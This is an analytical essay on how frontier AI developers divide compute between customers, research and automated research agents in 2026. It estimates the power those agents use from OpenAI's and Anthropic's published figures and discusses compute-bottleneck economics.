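On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would lease all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. It said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that the lease would provide more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month, and that this capacity would directly benefit subscribers. The same day, it stopped lowering usage limits for individual subscribers at peak hours and doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code.

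Anthropic's customers had at most 480 MW at the end of 2025, by the estimate given earlier. Another 300 MW would increase that by more than 60%, although Anthropic probably had more capacity by May. The limits on API use of Claude Opus rose by much more. The Decoder lists increases in output tokens per minute from twofold for the highest customer tier to tenfold for the lowest. A limit can rise faster than capacity because it affects only the customers who reach it.

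Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee while the capacity was being added in May and June, according to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes. If Colossus 1 were all that it received, the price would be:

$1.25 billion × 12 ÷ 300 MW = $50 million per megawatt per year

That is more than three times the $10 million to $15 million that Dylan Patel gave as the typical cost. The true price is lower, since Colossus 1 has more than 300 MW and the agreements also cover part of SpaceX's newer site, Colossus 2. Neither company has published the size of that part, so the difference can't be calculated. If the price was close to $50 million, Anthropic was paying a large premium to serve more customers without taking the capacity from its own research.

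SpaceX's prospectus described its lease to Anthropic as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX moved its own training to Colossus 2, but it could have used the leased site for its Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's. It can still do so later, because either side may end the lease with 90 days' notice. Anthropic would then have that long to replace more than 300 MW or reduce its service, and new sites take years to build.

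Anthropic's Dario Amodei phoned Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, to ask for capacity. Meta debated whether to supply chips and decided against it for now, according to unnamed people in *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, another Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times. These people gave no reason. Meta may have had no chips to spare, since it has itself arranged to use Google's, or it may not have wanted to help a competitor, though SpaceX was willing to.

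Price matters more between companies than between a developer and its subscribers. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to SemiAnalysis. CoreWeave, a large cloud company, raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. Many providers now want up to 30% of the contract in advance. These terms favor the largest developers, which can pay early and predict that they will need the chips. For two months, one startup in the Y Combinator program could not find a suitable contract for 120 chips. Some companies protect themselves by signing for more capacity than they need, which leaves less for everyone else.

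### Google's customers, products and researchers

Google's TPU chips serve its cloud customers, its own products such as Search, and the researchers at Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that Google plans how to divide this capacity in advance. The cloud division submits a plan, and Google weighs it alongside internal needs before signing long-term contracts with customers. Pichai also spends an hour a week reviewing how much compute each project and team uses.

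"Anything we commit to a customer is sacrosanct," he said. So when a new site opens late or a training run needs more chips than expected, Google has to make up the shortfall by taking capacity from uses that aren't under contract. Cloud customers who haven't signed yet can also lose out. Pichai told investors that cloud revenue "would have been higher if we were able to meet the demand", MarketBeat reported.

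Google chooses between proposals by comparing their expected returns. Alphabet's finance chief said in March that she asks what compute for Search, Cloud or the robotaxi company Waymo would yield, and places the answers on a scale from near-term and fairly certain to long-term and experimental. Models that support the whole company, such as Gemini, form a separate layer underneath. For early projects, Pichai said he looks at technical progress and estimates "in some intuitive way" what they could be worth in five to ten years. Decisions about research therefore still depend heavily on judgment.

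Several former DeepMind researchers think this judgment has favored Gemini and paying customers too much. In The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Andrew Dai says he found that Gemini could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He wanted to work on the problem but concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google, so he left to found a company. Dai also says that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work. In that case, research lost capacity to other research rather than to customers.

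Google used to give its researchers more control. At Google Brain, which became part of Google DeepMind in 2023, each researcher received credits to spend on chips, whose price rose and fell with demand. Anna Goldie, who worked there, recalled that researchers pooled their credits and used those of colleagues who were asleep or on vacation. Such a market lets researchers pursue unusual ideas without convincing a manager. But it spreads chips over many small projects, which makes it harder to gather the large number that a leading language model needs.

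DeepMind still reserves some compute for individual researchers, but the supply shrinks when the company trains a large model. According to Dai, researchers who want more compute now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left the company in 2023, said that researchers who do not work on the main models "won't have any accelerators", meaning AI chips.

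These critics speak under their own names and describe events they saw, which makes their accounts stronger than most in this field. But they are not neutral, because most of them now run or work for startups that compete with Google for researchers, partly by offering them control over their own compute. Ioannis Antonoglou left in 2024 because he thought Google was giving too little compute to the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning (RL). Developers have since put far more compute into RL, so he seems to have been right about its importance. However, people whose ideas turned out badly are less likely to tell reporters about them.

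Executives can also overrule the process. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, sometimes moves compute to projects he considers important, according to unnamed people cited by Hindustan Times. The same report says that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams less than two years later that Google had cut the team's compute in favor of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterward. An override can rescue a good project that a formal ranking undervalues, but it also means no other team can rely on its budget. Google is setting up executive councils to divide compute between cloud contracts, products and long-term research, according to Hoodline (2026), which cites The Information. The councils will make budgets more reliable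 only if Brin accepts their decisions.

The departures may reflect a dispute over which research Google should do, and they are not proof that it divided its compute badly. Dan Shipper, the head of the AI company Every, argued that Google had to catch up in coding, whereas Hassabis cared more about fundamental research that currently mattered less to competition. Shipper is an outside observer, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that Google did not attribute its change of leadership to delayed models. If Shipper is right, more compute would have made the dispute less urgent without settling it.

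Sales to competitors make the shortage worse. Tech Brew cites a CNBC report that Google's researchers resent the sale of compute to Anthropic because it limits their own projects. Google said its process balances current customers' needs with long-term investment in research. Both can be true, because revenue from Anthropic can pay for research chips, but researchers can't use those chips until they have been made and installed.

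### Does research give way to customers hour by hour?

Training runs day and night, but customers use AI mostly while they are awake. In ChinaTalk, Heim describes research and customers as constantly competing for compute within companies. He wonders whether developers run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. A reader objected that companies don't shift compute between research and customers so flexibly, because each research team has a budget fixed in advance and always keeps enough experiments waiting to use all of it.

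An example shows what is at stake. Suppose that customers need 500 MW during Anthropic's peak period, which is 30 of the 168 hours in a week, and 350 MW at other times. A developer that reserves 500 MW for them all week leaves 150 MW idle for 138 hours:

150 MW × 138 ÷ 168 ≈ 123 MW idle on average

If it reserves only 350 MW and borrows the rest from research at peak times, research loses much less:

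150 MW × 30 ÷ 168 ≈ 27 MW on average

These demand figures are invented, and real demand changes more gradually. Still, a developer has a strong incentive to shift capacity between customers and research over the course of the day. But not all research can stop for six hours every weekday. A large training run would have to save its state and restart, leaving thousands of chips idle in the meantime. Small experiments, research agents and the attempts used in RL are easier to interrupt, so they are better suited to the capacity that customers leave free at night.

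Anthropic's peak-hour limits suggest that lending research chips to customers has not freed enough capacity to meet demand. If Anthropic could easily have switched those chips to customers every morning, it would have had less reason to annoy its subscribers with limits. The limits don't rule out lending, since Anthropic may already have given customers all the research capacity it could interrupt. Anthropic describes its compute as a single shared resource, which would be consistent with its lending research chips or not.

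Google's experience supports part of the reader's objection. Pichai describes planning in advance, which fits the idea of fixed budgets, but Dai's account shows that Google broke such budgets when a large training run needed the chips. The projects that lost chips waited about three months, so Google was not adjusting by the hour. OpenAI took weeks to close the Sora app and months to close the API. The only hourly adjustment in these cases was Anthropic's quota, which changed how much customers could use and had no known effect on research.

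Research and customers would still compete for power even if research budgets were always fully used, a claim for which the reader gave no evidence. A team that always has experiments waiting could use any additional megawatt, so every megawatt a company assigns to customers delays some research. This competition happens mainly when the company sets the budgets, and much less from hour to hour.

### Was power the cause of the shortage?

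Most of these accounts describe a shortage of compute but don't show that a lack of electricity caused it. Friar spoke of compute, as did OpenAI when it explained why it closed Sora, and the disputes at Google are about chips. On Cheeky Pint, Pichai named silicon wafer production as a fundamental constraint, along with memory and the time it takes to get permits, but he considered power "more solvable".

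J.J. Kardwell, the chief executive of the cloud company Vultr, put more emphasis on power, telling the Wall Street Journal that data centers take too long to build and that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for". Hindustan Times blames the shortage on energy use in its headline, but Kardwell's remark is the only direct evidence for this in the article. The rest concerns demand, outages and the price of renting chips. Renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour in April, 48% more than two months earlier. That price covers the chip, the building and the electricity, so a shortage of any of them would raise it.

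The SpaceX lease also doesn't show whether Anthropic had been waiting for a power connection, cooling or chips. Colossus 1 already had all three, which is why Anthropic could start using it within a month.

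## How much power do automated researchers use?

Running research agents probably takes only a few percent of a leading developer's power. OpenAI's published figures suggest a share of about 1.5% in August 2026, though it could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7% under other reasonable assumptions. The experiments that agents launch probably use more power, but how much is far harder to estimate.

### Agents and their experiments

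Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test a new way of filtering training data. The agent reads the existing code, writes a script, starts a trial run on 64 H100s and reads the results ten hours later. The agent's own work is internal inference, and the trial run is an experiment. If the agent works for two hours and draws 3 kW, which is near the top of the range estimated below, the energy use is:

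Agent: 3 kW × 2 hours = 6 kWh

Trial run: 64 × 1.45 kW × 10 hours ≈ 930 kWh

The size and length of the run are invented, and many tasks involve no run. When an agent fixes a bug in a data pipeline, running the agent uses nearly all the power the task needs. The ratio therefore depends on what developers ask their agents to do.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers log every job on their chips. Each agent's entry would list the research jobs it launched, and each job's entry would name the agent that started it, so an auditor could add up the power used by the agents and their jobs. A company's total for internal inference would not isolate this figure, because the paper's category includes evaluations and RL attempts, which may take far more power than the coding agents. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic publish measurements of their agents in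 money, time and tasks, which outsiders have to convert to power.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the median researcher at the company was using more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means any member of the research organization, including people who build its infrastructure or manage projects. The data cover most, but not all, of their agent use.

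Both amounts use API prices, which an outside customer would pay for the same tokens. Fortune (2026) described the $600 as computing costs, but OpenAI's own cost is lower because the price includes a profit margin.

Agent use has grown very fast. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the research department's median use, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI's chart shows median daily spending rising from near zero in February to about $50 in April, $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, part of the jump may reflect a higher price per token. Dollars would then be a poor measure of how much work the agents did. They may still be a better guide to power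 than tokens, because a model that costs more per token often needs more computation per token.

OpenAI also compared the agents' running time with human working time. Until June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day:

3.1 × 8 hours = 24.8 agent-hours per human workday

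This is like having one agent running around the clock for each member of the organization. It measures only time, so an hour when an agent makes no progress counts as much as an hour when it solves a problem.

People still have to supervise much of this work. In the six months before the report, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. When OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by type of work, research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. It has grown since, but technical help and monitoring runs have also grown notably. High-level planning takes very few tokens. The need for human direction limits how many agents one researcher can usefully employ, and so how much power those agents can use.

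The number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly over this period, so agents may not be the cause of the increase. The count doesn't measure the size of experiments, so it could rise even as power use falls, for example if a researcher runs ten small tests instead of one large one.

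### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, gives different figures. The best known is that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale used for this figure, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

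Anthropic derived these shares from Slack messages and other records of its work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points to the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to judge work that AI did. The more serious problem for estimating power use is that the shares measure work rather than power. A task that Claude leads could be a small correction to a program or a long series of training runs, so 26% of the work could use much more or much less than 26% of the research power.

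The number of agents is a more useful measure. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. The running time of OpenAI's agents implies far fewer, an average of only about 4,100 over a working day even if its research organization had 4,000 people. The two companies are probably counting different things. Anthropic's figure includes engineering, and it may include agents waiting for a program to finish.

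The pace of the agents' work suggests that many do wait. Anthropic's monitoring analyzed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August:

1 billion ÷ (30,000 agents × 31 days × 24 hours) ≈ 45 decisions per agent-hour

If nearly all of those decisions came from this one platform, each agent made one roughly every 80 seconds. An agent could have been writing for that whole time, but a test or a data transfer would also explain the gap.

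One can make a rough estimate of the power these agents need from the serving speeds that Epoch AI calculated for Kimi K2.6. Assume that each agent writes 50 tokens a second without a break, so that all 30,000 write 1.5 million. One megawatt of GB200 racks produces about 800,000 tokens a second for requests of the size an average programming agent makes, and about 66,000 in long sessions. Assume also that Anthropic's models take 3.75 times as much compute per token as Kimi, like the earlier estimate for GPT-5.5:

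Average requests: 1.5 million ÷ 800,000 × 3.75 ≈ 7 MW

Long sessions: 1.5 million ÷ 66,000 × 3.75 ≈ 85 MW

That is 0.2 to 2.8 kW per agent, and 0.5% to 6% of the 1.4 GW that Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic's fleet has grown since then, which lowers the share, and any time the agents spent waiting would lower it further. Larger models would raise it. Anthropic's strongest internal models may well need several times more compute per token than GPT-5.5, but nobody outside the company knows.

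The existing outside checks concern the speed of research rather than its power use. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers can't fully check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers go faster.

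### An estimate for OpenAI

Converting OpenAI's spending figures into a share of its compute requires the number of people, their mean spending and the true cost of serving the tokens. OpenAI's report on its agents gives none of these, so any estimate has to assume all three.

The first is that the research organization has 2,000 members. This is a guess, and the table below also tries 1,000 and 4,000.

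The second is that mean spending is $2,000 a day. The median is no substitute for the mean, because a few heavy users account for much of the total. The two published figures do set a minimum. A tenth of the people spend at least $7,000 and another four-tenths at least $600, so even if the other half spent nothing, the mean would be:

0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940

There is no such limit at the top. If spending follows a lognormal distribution, which often fits quantities such as income where a few people have much more than the rest, the median and the 90th percentile determine the mean:

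σ = ln(7,000 ÷ 600) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 1.92

Mean = $600 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ $3,800

The assumed $2,000 lies between these two values, but the agents' running time suggests that the true figure may be nearer the lower one. Spread over 24.8 agent-hours, $2,000 a day is about $81 an hour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which agents worked on an AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. The comparison is imperfect because that project was at another company and used an earlier model, and because OpenAI's running time may leave out some of the secondary agents that an agent starts. Still, a mean of $3,800 a day would require $153 an hour, which seems high.

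The third assumption, based on Epoch AI's guess about the profit margin on GPT-5.5, is that serving the tokens costs OpenAI half of the API price. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 suggest a range from about a third of revenue, which is what it cost to serve paying users, to about two-thirds, which is what all inference cost, including for free users.

With these assumptions, and the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026:

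2,000 people × $2,000 × 50% = $2 million a day

$50 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $137 million a day

$2 million ÷ $137 million ≈ 1.5%

The table's last column converts the cost to IT power at $14 million per megawatt per year, roughly OpenAI's average in 2025. At that price, $50 billion would pay for an average of about 3.6 GW.

| Assumptions | Cost per day | Share of OpenAI's compute | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
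| 2,000 people, $2,000 a day, cost 50% of price | $2.0 million | 1.5% | 52 MW |
| 1,000 people | $1.0 million | 0.7% | 26 MW |
| 4,000 people | $4.0 million | 2.9% | 104 MW |
| Mean of $940 | $0.9 million | 0.7% | 25 MW |
| Mean of $3,800 | $3.8 million | 2.8% | 99 MW |
| Cost one-third of price | $1.3 million | 1.0% | 35 MW |
| Cost two-thirds of price | $2.7 million | 1.9% | 70 MW |
| All three at the low value | $0.3 million | 0.2% | 8 MW |
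| All three at the high value | $10.1 million | 7.4% | 264 MW |

No single assumption changes the share by much more than a factor of two. A smaller uncertainty is that the calculation treats every day alike. If people use agents only on weekdays, the share falls from 1.5% to about 1%. Another is that the calculation leaves out agents used by OpenAI's engineers and other staff outside research, as well as the part of researchers' use that is missing from OpenAI's data.

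Growth matters more than any of these, so an estimate for August is a poor guide even to the end of the year. Median spending roughly quadrupled between June and late August. If mean spending quadrupled again while OpenAI's compute grew by half, the agents' share would rise from 1.5% to about 4%.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025 Romeo Dean published a compute forecast for AI 2027 that divides a leading developer's compute among six uses. For the forecast, he assumed this developer would be OpenAI. In his summary, running research agents takes 5–10% of compute in 2027, their experiments 35% and synthetic data 20%. His full table gives shares for each period, and the last column here applies those for late 2027 to the roughly 10 GW he expected the company to use by that December.

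| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 | Power, late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 2.0 GW |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% | 2.2 GW |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% | 3.5 GW |
| Running research agents | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 0.6 GW |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% | 1.3 GW |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 0.4 GW |

Dean called this part of his work "a best guess not an informed forecast". He started from an estimate that OpenAI used an average of 250,000 H100s in 2024, and looked for workloads that would plausibly use them. For training, he listed 100,000 H100s for four months of pretraining and the same number for two and a half months of RL. Together these make up about 22% of the year's compute, much less than the 40% in his table. For research agents, he assumed an average of 1,000 H100s. He checked that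 this was reasonable for 1,000 employees, each of whom would have had about 16 minutes of generated text a day.

The shares for 2027 depend on the scenario, in which AI becomes better than any human programmer in March 2027 and surpasses human researchers later that year. The company then delays releasing its best models and improves the model it has instead of pretraining a large new one. If AI advances more slowly, there is little reason to expect these shares at the end of 2027.

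The method behind the monitoring figures is simpler, but it doesn't reproduce them. Dean assumed that a monitor would use a tenth as much power as the model it watches and check half of all text, so he added the shares for customers and research agents and divided by 20. For 2026 this gives 1.6%, close to the 2% in the table. For late 2027 it gives (13% + 6%) ÷ 20 ≈ 1%, a quarter of the table's figure.

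The forecast's financial section put the leading company's compute costs at $16 billion for 2025 and $40 billion for 2026. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, so the forecast was about right for the first year and somewhat low for the second.

Dean had OpenAI in mind when he forecast that customers' share would be 30% in 2025, but inference took about half of the company's compute spending that year. His 28% forecast for 2026 may describe Anthropic fairly well, since paid and free customers together took at most 34% there in the first half of the year.

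Dean's forecast that research agents would use 4% of compute in 2026 is above the central estimate of 1.5% but inside its range. He expected their compute to increase about 64 times between 2024 and 2026, from 1% of 250,000 H100 equivalents to 4% of 4 million. OpenAI's 24.8 agent-hours per human workday are about 90 times the 16 minutes in his check for 2024. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since an agent's running time includes reading and waiting, but they suggest that he foresaw the scale of the increase.

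The shares for experiments, training runs and synthetic data are much harder to check. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about 7% of its compute budget on final training runs of released models and about two-thirds on all other research and development. Dean's 40% for training must include many runs that never led to a release, which Epoch AI would count with the experiments. His 4% for experiments could therefore be right under his own definition, but it can't be compared with Epoch AI's figures.

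The example in Dean and Larsen's proposal, a newer set of numbers from the same author, gives 19% of compute to customers and 64% to research that makes AI more capable. It only shows what a company's report might look like, and it doesn't separate agents from experiments. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues for regular reports of this kind with outside auditors. Such reports could be used to test the forecast for 2027 if they listed agents, experiments and synthetic data separately.

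### Why more agents need more experiments

In the forecast, the agents' share of power stays at 6% throughout 2027, while the experiments' share more than doubles. Dean's reason is that research labor becomes abundant. Once a company has more agents than it can supply with experiments, another agent mostly adds to the queue, so the power is more useful for running the experiments already waiting.

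A person who needs two days to write the code for a test can launch only a few tests a week, but with an agent that writes it in an hour, the same person can launch dozens, and each needs chips. Anthropic says that carrying out research now takes its own staff almost no time but still uses compute. It argues that progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. Both companies have an interest in saying this because they are raising money to buy compute, but the mechanism is plausible even without their statements.

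It can even make internal inference fall as automated research grows. Suppose that a developer has 700 MW for automated research, and that each unit of research needs 1 MW for agents and 6 MW for experiments, roughly the ratio in the forecast for late 2027. It can then do 100 units:

100 MW for agents + 600 MW for experiments = 700 MW

Now a better model lets agents do the same work with half the power. Each unit needs 6.5 MW, so the developer can do 700 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 108 units:

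54 MW for agents + 646 MW for experiments = 700 MW

The company does 8% more research, yet the power its agents use has nearly halved. An outsider who could see only the power used for internal inference would think that automated research was declining.

The example assumes that agents and experiments are needed in fixed proportions. But agents can replace some experiments, by finding a mistake before a run starts or by working out from earlier results what a new run would show. They can also reduce the computing time each experiment needs. Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up code that trains a small AI model. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast on average, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. A leading developer's main training code has had far more work than this test code, so it leaves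 less room for improvement. Where agents make experiments faster, researchers may run more of them, just as customers use more tokens when prices fall.

How much power do agents and experiments take together? The forecast has 1.5 times as much compute for experiments as for agents in 2026, and almost six times as much in late 2027. Applied to OpenAI's estimated 52 MW for agents, these ratios give:

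52 MW × 2.5 ≈ 130 MW, or about 4% of OpenAI's compute

52 MW × 6.8 ≈ 355 MW, or about 10%

These figures rely on a guess for the ratio and an uncertain estimate for the agents. Anthropic's safety project allows another rough calculation. The project's $22.50 per agent-hour appears to cover all the compute it used, including the experiments that the agents designed and ran. If all 30,000 of Anthropic's agents used compute at that rate, they would cost $5.9 billion a year, or 15% of the company's annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. That share is probably too high for most of the agents, since they likely launch fewer experiments than the project's agents did. But the project's experiments were small, and an agent working on a leading model's training could use far more compute.

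The answer also depends on which experiments count as automated. A training run uses the same power whether a researcher starts it by hand or tells an agent to start it, but if an agent starts it, a company could count all of that power as automated research. AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, so the loosest definition would cover nearly all of the company's research, and therefore more than half of its compute.

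Anthropic's own definition must be narrower. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part it classes as AI-driven. The AI-driven part was therefore at most about half of the total, because otherwise the safety work within it would have exceeded 6% of the total. This limit is approximate because both percentages are rounded and Anthropic calls them conservative.

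An experiment run by an agent adds to power demand only if a person would not have launched it anyway. OpenAI's record number of experiments per person must include some that would not have happened without agents, but its compute grew at the same time, so the figures don't show how many there were or whether they were worth the power.

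## When would a developer take power from customers to give it to automated research?

A developer gains by moving power from customers to automated research when the research is worth more than the lost revenue and the developer can't get more power elsewhere for less. At the end of 2025, OpenAI earned about $2 billion a year from every 100 MW that served its customers. The return on using the same power for research is far less certain, and depends largely on how much each better model speeds up work on the next one.

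### What 100 MW earns from customers

Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, answered critics of OpenAI's spending by comparing its revenue with its computing power. Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* lists the figures: annualized revenue of $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. If half of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 served customers, in line with its spending, those customers brought in:

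$20 billion ÷ 0.95 GW ≈ $21 billion per GW a year, or $2.1 billion per 100 MW

The ratio may not have changed much since. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). OpenAI's planned spending for 2026 would pay for an average of about 3.6 GW at the previous year's prices. If half of that power serves customers, annualized revenue is $22 billion per GW serving them.

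Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* reports Friar's claim of a direct relationship between computing power and revenue. The two grew together, with revenue staying between $10 billion and $10.5 billion per GW of total power in all three years. But revenue also helps pay for computing power, so the two could grow together even if the newest capacity brought in few sales.

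These figures are averages, and the last 100 MW may earn less. OpenAI's own growth gives a rough idea of how much less. In 2024 about 26% of its compute spending went to inference, which suggests 0.16 GW for customers at the end of that year. The serving capacity that it added in 2025 then earned:

($20 billion − $6 billion) ÷ (0.95 GW − 0.16 GW) ≈ $18 billion per GW

This calculation applies each year's spending shares to year-end power, and better models also raised revenue, so the true figure for the last megawatt could be even lower.

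How much a developer loses also depends on which customers lose service. Free users took 40–50% of OpenAI's inference compute in 2025, and at first the company could cut their service without losing any revenue. But OpenAI has begun to show them advertisements, which Sevilla and colleagues think could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year. Free users had roughly 430 MW, so that would be $5 billion to $35 billion a year per GW. Free access is also OpenAI's main way of attracting paying customers. Some products earn much less. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that generating Sora videos used about $250 million of compute in late 2025, enough to pay for 18 MW for a year, while Sora's revenue was probably negligible.

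| Who loses 100 MW | Revenue lost per year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's customers, on average | $2.1 billion |
| Customers served by the capacity OpenAI added in 2025 | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI's free users, without advertising | None directly |
| OpenAI's free users, with advertising | $0.5–3.5 billion |
| Anthropic's customers, at Dylan Patel's highest figure | $5 billion |

Anthropic's accounts support the last row. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.3 billion and spent at most $3.0 billion on compute for paying and free users, so it earned at least $5.40 for every dollar of that compute. If a megawatt of compute costs $10 million per year, that is at least $54 million per megawatt per year. Anthropic was turning demand away, so another megawatt for customers who pay by the token might have earned close to the average. A megawatt that only raised usage limits for flat-rate subscribers would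 have earned nothing at first.

Moving power from customers to research doesn't save the developer any rent, because the chips keep running, but it may save sales commissions. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, so it would lose about $1.7 billion for every 100 MW it moved, net of Microsoft's share.

### What research has to return

The main attraction of research is that better software raises the output of every megawatt a developer already has. A gain of a few percent across a whole fleet can be worth more than a new site. Suppose OpenAI had permanently moved 100 of the 950 MW serving its customers to research. To serve customers as well as before, each remaining megawatt would have had to do about 12% more work (950 ÷ 850 ≈ 1.118).

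An 11.8% increase is small compared with the usual pace of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of a given capability to about a third each year. At that pace, an 11.8% gain takes about 37 days, so the extra 100 MW would have to put OpenAI's research about 37 days ahead of where it would otherwise be.

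The move would raise research compute from 950 MW to 1,050 MW, or by 10.5%, but the number of researchers would stay the same. By one estimate, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, raising one input by 1% raises total research effort by that input's share of the budget. With two-thirds of the budget going to compute, effort rises by:

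1.105^(2/3) ≈ 1.069, or 6.9%

More effort doesn't speed up progress forever, because new ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues observe that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. From this they infer that 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient than they would have been. Customers would therefore end up with the equivalent of:

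850 MW × 1.069 ≈ 909 MW

That is less than the 950 MW they started with, so on these figures more efficient service alone never makes up for the power taken from customers. The calculation also assumes that progress helps serving as much as training. Some improvements work mainly at large scale. One study found that algorithms for pretraining improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A developer that serves most customers with small models may therefore gain less.

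This result could change if research agents raise research effort by much more than their share of the budget, or if better models speed up the research that follows.

### Can agents make up for missing experiments?

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

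F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is the compute for experiments and L is cognitive labor, which people or AI agents can supply. The weight γ sets how much compute matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, enough agents can make up for almost any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, effort can't rise above a ceiling set by K, however many agents the company runs. If σ is exactly 1, the function becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling, although each additional agent helps less than the last.

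For example, let agents multiply labor by 100 while the compute for experiments stays the same. With γ = 0.5, and effort before the change equal to 1:

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort with 100 times the labor | 2.0 | 30 |
| Gain from then doubling compute for experiments | 98% | 8% |
| Gain from then doubling labor again | 0.5% | 89% |

The debate about σ mostly concerns whether AI could cause an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves ever faster without needing more chips. But σ also affects how a developer should divide its power. If σ is low and agents are already plentiful, experiments are the bottleneck in research, and each megawatt moved from customers to experiments is very valuable. A shortage of compute thus makes an explosion less likely but gives the developer more reason to move power to research. If σ is high, the developer can make great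 progress by running more agents. Agents probably use only a few percent of its power today, so it can double their number without taking much from customers.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies respond by buying far more compute per employee, staff and compute are good substitutes. From 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu obtained σ = 2.58.

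They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Because those models grew fast, such experiments became more expensive relative to wages even as chips became cheaper. This version gave σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labor can't replace large experiments at all.

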